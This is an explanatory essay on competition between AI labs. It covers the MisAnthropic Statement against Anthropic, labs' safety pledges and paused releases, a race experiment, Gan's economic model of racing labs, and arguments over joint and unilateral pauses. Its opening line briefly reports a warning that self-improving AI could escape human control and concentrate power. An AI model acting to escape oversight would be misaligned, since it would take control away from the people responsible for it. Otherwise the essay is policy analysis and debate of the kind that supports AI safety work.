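*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, criticizes Anthropic for warning that self-improving AI could escape human control and concentrate power, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It urges people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

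CAIS organised the statement a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that the share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and that the statement soon had over 1,000 signatures. The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Lee Glashow, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and the founder of PauseAI. Other signers include Émile Torres, a critic of FLI's 2023 letter, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

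Verdon presumably doesn't object to racing. The breadth of the list shows that people with very different views distrust Anthropic's description of itself, but it is much weaker evidence that they accept the race argument. Some signers also have their own AI businesses.

The charges rest on different kinds of evidence. Anthropic did drop its pause commitment. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that CAIS also says the company presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. A draft bill of Anthropic's that leaked in October gives some support to the lobbying charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei's proposals the following month left the states more freedom.

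Anthropic can race to build a technology it fears without the inconsistency its critics allege. If it believes that someone will build the technology anyway, it may think the world is better off with a careful builder in front. According to Fortune (2026), Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left in September, said his former colleagues at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake. A common rule would free people in Anthropic's position to be more careful, but it would have to force people who don't see the danger to be careful too.

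Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and another signer, argues that a lab that builds a dangerous technology because others would build it worse has a greater duty to change the circumstances that supposedly force it to. He doesn't claim to know whether building it is moral (Soares, 2026, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*). Anthropic can point to Amodei's calls for a slowdown, though these came seven months after it dropped its own commitment to pause.

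### The race to the top

Amodei argues that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer because other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes and face pressure to match its practices. He thinks this "race to the top" counteracts the race to the bottom. He stresses that it does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

Recruitment is the mechanism Amodei describes in most detail. Many candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

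Amodei also admits that while a leading lab has more power to raise other labs' standards, "being ahead also accelerates the field". The two effects could cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new generation of models carries a 2% risk of disaster, and that Anthropic's example lowers this to 1.5%. If Anthropic also causes the industry to build four generations in the time it would otherwise have built three, the total risk is about 6% either way. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, but he gives no estimate of how much the company has accelerated the field.

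There is documentary evidence that safety practices spread between labs. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that its adoption of two kinds of safety report "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP", meaning the Responsible Scaling Policy. The same framework also shows how competition could lower standards, because in it OpenAI reserved the right to weaken its safeguards if a rival did.

To confirm Amodei's account, a researcher would want to know what candidates told the labs they rejected, and whether those labs then changed their practices. If the account is right, practices that recruits care about should spread faster than equally useful ones they have never heard of. Practices that slow a lab down would be a better test than those that don't, such as a report format, which a lab can copy without losing any time. On that test, Anthropic's change of policy fits poorly with the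 account. In explaining why it gave up its commitment to pause alone, Anthropic assumed that rivals would have carried on, so it evidently didn't expect them to follow its example.

Embedded evaluators are a more demanding practice, and the timing looks promising for Amodei's argument. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026 and announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

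OpenAI followed Anthropic within weeks, though Anthropic's example may not have been the reason. OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face incident, and the White House accord had called for outside auditors in the meantime. Evaluators inside a lab can see whether it shortens its tests, which outsiders in 2025 had to learn from anonymous employees.

### Releases that labs held back

OpenAI has also slowed down without waiting for its rivals. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had Critical capabilities in cybersecurity, and it paused some of the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and said the model needed stronger safeguards (OpenAI, 2026, *Path to Astra*). It released Astra within days, about a month after the pause (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good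 Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). At the end of September it pulled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1, over security worries, according to Hale (2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*).

These decisions count against the claim that labs always put speed first. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and a partial pause followed by new safeguards is at least close to that. However, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and it was still rewriting the framework in mid-August, when Astra may already have reached that level. A month may have been enough time to revise it properly, but a company with rivals close behind has a strong reason to decide that a month is enough.

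| Case | Less or later safety work? | Short of a promise? | Because of competition? | The lab's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testing time, 2025 | Less time, with the effect on quality in dispute | Possibly for models before o3 | Anonymous sources say so, but one cites demand | Automation makes testing more efficient |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | Not by itself | No, OpenAI changed the promise | Yes, by its own terms | Its safeguards would stay stronger than the rival's |
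| Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Report about three weeks after release | In dispute | No direct evidence | It honoured its commitments |
| Anthropic's pause commitment, 2026 | No evidence of less testing | No, Anthropic withdrew the promise | Yes, by its own reasoning, though a critic sees a sales motive | Pausing alone would do little to reduce risk |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | California alleges inadequate safeguards | Unproven | Unproven | It is strengthening security and monitoring |
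| OpenAI's release of Astra, 2026 | No, OpenAI paused some work and added safeguards | Mostly kept, but the new framework was late | Competition would have favoured an earlier release | The model needed stronger safeguards |

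## Does competition between labs make the case for a pause?

Case studies can't easily show what a lab would have done without rivals. Researchers have studied this with an experiment that put people in an artificial race and with an economic model of the labs.

### An experiment with a two-player race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants raced each other. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After six rounds, a player who always chose Unsafe would be on 9 steps, and one who always chose Safe would be on 6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round, so players didn't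 know when it would end.

A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback. The risk rose with the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, a player who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% risk.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players were no more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with one of 60%, and a separate measure of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

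The researchers then explored the data for other patterns, which gives weaker evidence because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a choice, to analyse 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest predictor was the opponent's previous move. An Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002), which would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

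The evidence about falling behind is weaker, and the paper's title overstates it. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step further behind (coefficient on lead −0.296, p = 0.048). Without the players' first-round choices in the analysis, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, an additional coefficient of 0.466 more than offsets the negative one, so these players chose Unsafe slightly more often when they were further ahead.

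The experiment suggests that people in a race respond to a careless opponent by being careless themselves. It can't show that competition lowers safety, because it had no comparison group of people who played without an opponent. The players also had more reason to be careful than a lab would, because they bore the risk of their own Unsafe moves, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. And they were individuals playing a short game, while a lab's decisions pass through managers, investors and safety staff.

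### A model of the race

Formal models of this kind for AI began with "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. "Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI" (2026), by the economist Gan, quantifies a race in which the labs also endanger each other.

Three labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A slower lab learns more about safety before it reaches each level of capability, but it spends more months exposed to the danger of the models it already has.

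Each lab tries to maximize

*U* = *e*^(−*H*) × *e*^(−*rT*) × (*B* + *p*Π)

Here *H* measures the danger from all the labs together, and *e*^(−*H*) is the probability that no catastrophe happens. *T* is the number of months the lab takes to finish, and *r* is the share of value it loses for each month it waits, which is 0.25%. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth *B*, and one lab also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. The lab's chance of winning the prize is *p*, which is higher if it finishes before its rivals. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals who tie with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three finish together.

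Suppose that *H* would fall by 0.06 if all three labs took a month longer. Each lab creates a third of the danger, so one that slows down alone reduces *H* by only 0.02, which raises its payoff by about 2%. But it loses 0.25% by waiting and about 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize, so it doesn't slow down. A common rule that delays all three labs leaves their chances of winning unchanged, so each gains about 6% and loses only 0.25%.

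In general, a racing lab accepts another month's delay only if the same delay by everyone would reduce *H* by at least 0.0825, which is three times the 2.75% it loses. Under a common rule a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, so the labs go far more slowly:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
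| One lab slows down alone | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at its rivals | Differs by lab | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The unlimited common rule is almost a pause, since capability research nearly stops. The labs still finish after 69 months because Gan assumes their computing power keeps doubling every six months. Gan also chose the rule that is best for the labs, without counting what the public would lose in a catastrophe or by waiting for better AI. In this model, then, FLI was right that labs would welcome a joint pause.

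The risk comes partly from competition for the prize and partly from labs ignoring much of the danger they create. If a lottery decided who won, each lab would still ignore two-thirds of the danger it creates, but the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If the labs still competed but counted all the danger from their own research, the probability would fall to 33%.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

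The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then calculated how much finishing early must improve a lab's chance of the prize to make them do so. The model estimates what a common rule would achieve if labs were racing this fast, but it can't confirm that they are.

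If the probability of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still lowers it to 3.8%. If the probability is below about 11.8%, competition for the prize can no longer explain the assumed speed, because the labs would go at least that fast even if a lottery decided the winner. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, but expects the risk in a full-speed takeoff to be higher than general estimates. The calculation also fails for takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months. Labs race even harder when the takeoff is that short, if the advantage of finishing early stays at its original strength.

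### Audits without a speed limit

The White House accord provides for audits but sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model it does not slow the race. It could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. But if every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing labs put the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe in the model falls only to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1%. If audits instead make safety research more productive, the labs speed up in response, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

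This is a serious argument against relying on safety standards alone, such as a rule that every lab must test fully. However, Gan does not model how well the accord's monitoring works, and nobody in the model can stop a lab from going ahead with a dangerous system. Auditors with that power could limit speed.

In the model, labs would also slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. PauseAI, by contrast, suggests restricting the publication of more efficient training methods. Gan presents full openness as an ideal case, because in practice labs publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

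### A use for the time

In Gan's model, delay helps only because labs learn from it. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. Without that learning, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a rule common to all labs would not slow them.

Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 essentially because he thought labs would have learned too little from the models of that period, which could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

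*ai pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, may be unable to flourish while capability research is on hold. It cites the years before OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general system to study and worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments.

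Researchers can still study existing models during a pause in training. In 2023 they could have spent the proposed six months studying GPT-4, which was far more capable than GPT-3. The Future of Life Institute also wanted the time for writing safety protocols and arranging audits, neither of which requires more advanced models. Amodei's objection therefore weakens the scientific case for the 2023 pause more than the political case.

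By Amodei's own account, the objection no longer holds, because he thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years. Gan's figures, in which a delay of up to 12 months still leaves a 47% probability of catastrophe, seem to support Lifland, but they are not independent evidence because Gan's main assumptions come from the AI Futures Project.

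### Rivals in China

A pause of many years raises the concern that China would get ahead. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander makes fun of a cruder version of this objection. In the dialogue, an opponent keeps complaining that China would race ahead while America paused, and a supporter keeps answering that both countries would pause. The supporter concedes that China might refuse to agree, or might agree and then cheat.

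Under Lifland's plan, the US would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American labs would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

How long the US can pause depends on its lead. If it were eight months ahead, it could stop for six months of talks and still be two months ahead if they failed, but it could not stop for another six months without falling behind. Lifland says the slowdown needed is many years, far longer than the US lead, so an international deal is likely to be necessary. The objection therefore rules out a long pause by the US alone, but not a short or joint one.

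The same objection applies to Amodei's proposal. He believes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, but pacing, like a pause, would shrink it unless Chinese labs slowed down too. Gan's model can't settle the matter because it leaves out foreign labs.

### Talk of a race

Campaigners could also make the race worse by talking about it. Fernández Domingos and Han cite researchers, including Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh in 2018, who warn that race rhetoric may undermine cooperation on responsible AI.

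The two-lab example shows when this could happen. If a lab that shortens its testing alone gets 2.5, each lab does best to test fully as long as it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above two-thirds. A campaign that lowered a lab's estimate from 70% to 60% would therefore lead it to shorten its tests. If a lab that shortens its testing alone gets 4, each lab does best to shorten its tests whatever it expects its rival to do, so the campaign would not change its choice.

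The experiment offers a little support for the worry, since players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponents had. But they were reacting to their opponents' moves, and the experiment did not test whether describing the game differently would change anyone's choices. The danger is probably greater when a lab or a government uses the race as a reason to win it than when pause campaigners use it as a reason for everyone to stop. Still, a campaigner who says every lab always puts speed first gives a careful lab less reason to trust its rivals, and OpenAI's partial pause over Astra suggests the claim is too strong.

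### Should one lab stop alone?

Some critics of the labs think a company that fears its own technology should stop developing it even if its rivals continue. Alexander calls this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and argued against it in his essay "Against SURA". His definition, as quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also requires safety-minded employees to quit, even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than its competitors.

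Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, and he wants careful labs to be in a good position if it doesn't. The programmer Vitalik Buterin summarizes the fallback plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The careful labs race to get as far ahead as possible. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together, work only on making one system safe, and release it at the last possible moment before less careful labs catch up. Nobody can carry out this plan if the careful labs have already stopped.

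Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that monitoring and delays are expensive, so a lab needs a lead and some market power to afford them. If the leaders paused, Decker argues, the companies behind would catch up, and all of them would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says the company did not influence the views in it.

Buterin objects that this plan is functionally the same as an openly nationalist race, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good side speed up to stay ahead of the bad side. The objection is strong, since any lab that thinks it is the careful one can follow the same reasoning. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which Alexander says that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded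 companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree to pause.

A lab can also stop alone without leaving the field. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a frontier lab announce a halt to capability research, define the halt to suit its own teams, and move staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If others did not follow, the lab would resume training. At worst it would lose ground to its rivals during the pause, and it could still carry out Alexander's fallback plan.

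Irving also disputes that labs would find it easier to promise a pause on condition that others pause too. Such a promise commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. But Irving's lab would face a similar problem when deciding whether its rivals had done enough for it to stay paused.

In Gan's model, one lab that chooses on its own to slow down achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. Most of this comes from the lab's own restraint. If its rivals carried on at full speed, the probability of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to about 61%, because one of the three sources of danger would almost disappear. The rivals also slow down, which lowers the probability further, to 57%.

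In Gan's model, however, all three labs are equally careful. If the safest lab is the one that slows down, it removes less than a third of the danger, and the model also leaves out any extra harm a careless lab might do in the lead. Alexander's argument is therefore strongest against a careful lab stopping for good, and much weaker against a short pause of the kind Irving describes. Mowshowitz is unsure which way the effects go, but expects reasonable forms of unilateral stopping to help even if no global pause follows.

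### Competition law

Alexander's second choice, a pause among the most safety-minded labs, could get those labs into legal trouble because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Customers might have good reason to complain if the leading labs agreed to delay better products.

US antitrust law may allow some coordination between labs. Gan points to Justice Department guidance that applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition instead of condemning them automatically. Gan's model gives a reason to treat agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but Gan does not claim to have shown that an exemption would be harmless. Gan also cites the law firm Crowell & Moring, which says that even the White House accord's regular meetings on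 safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

An exemption from competition law would make an agreement between labs legal but would not make them keep it, since a lab could still improve its chance of winning by secretly speeding up. A law that limits every lab avoids both problems because it needs no agreement between rivals and can impose penalties. So competition law is a greater obstacle to the voluntary limits that lab leaders have proposed than to the compulsory pause that campaigners want.
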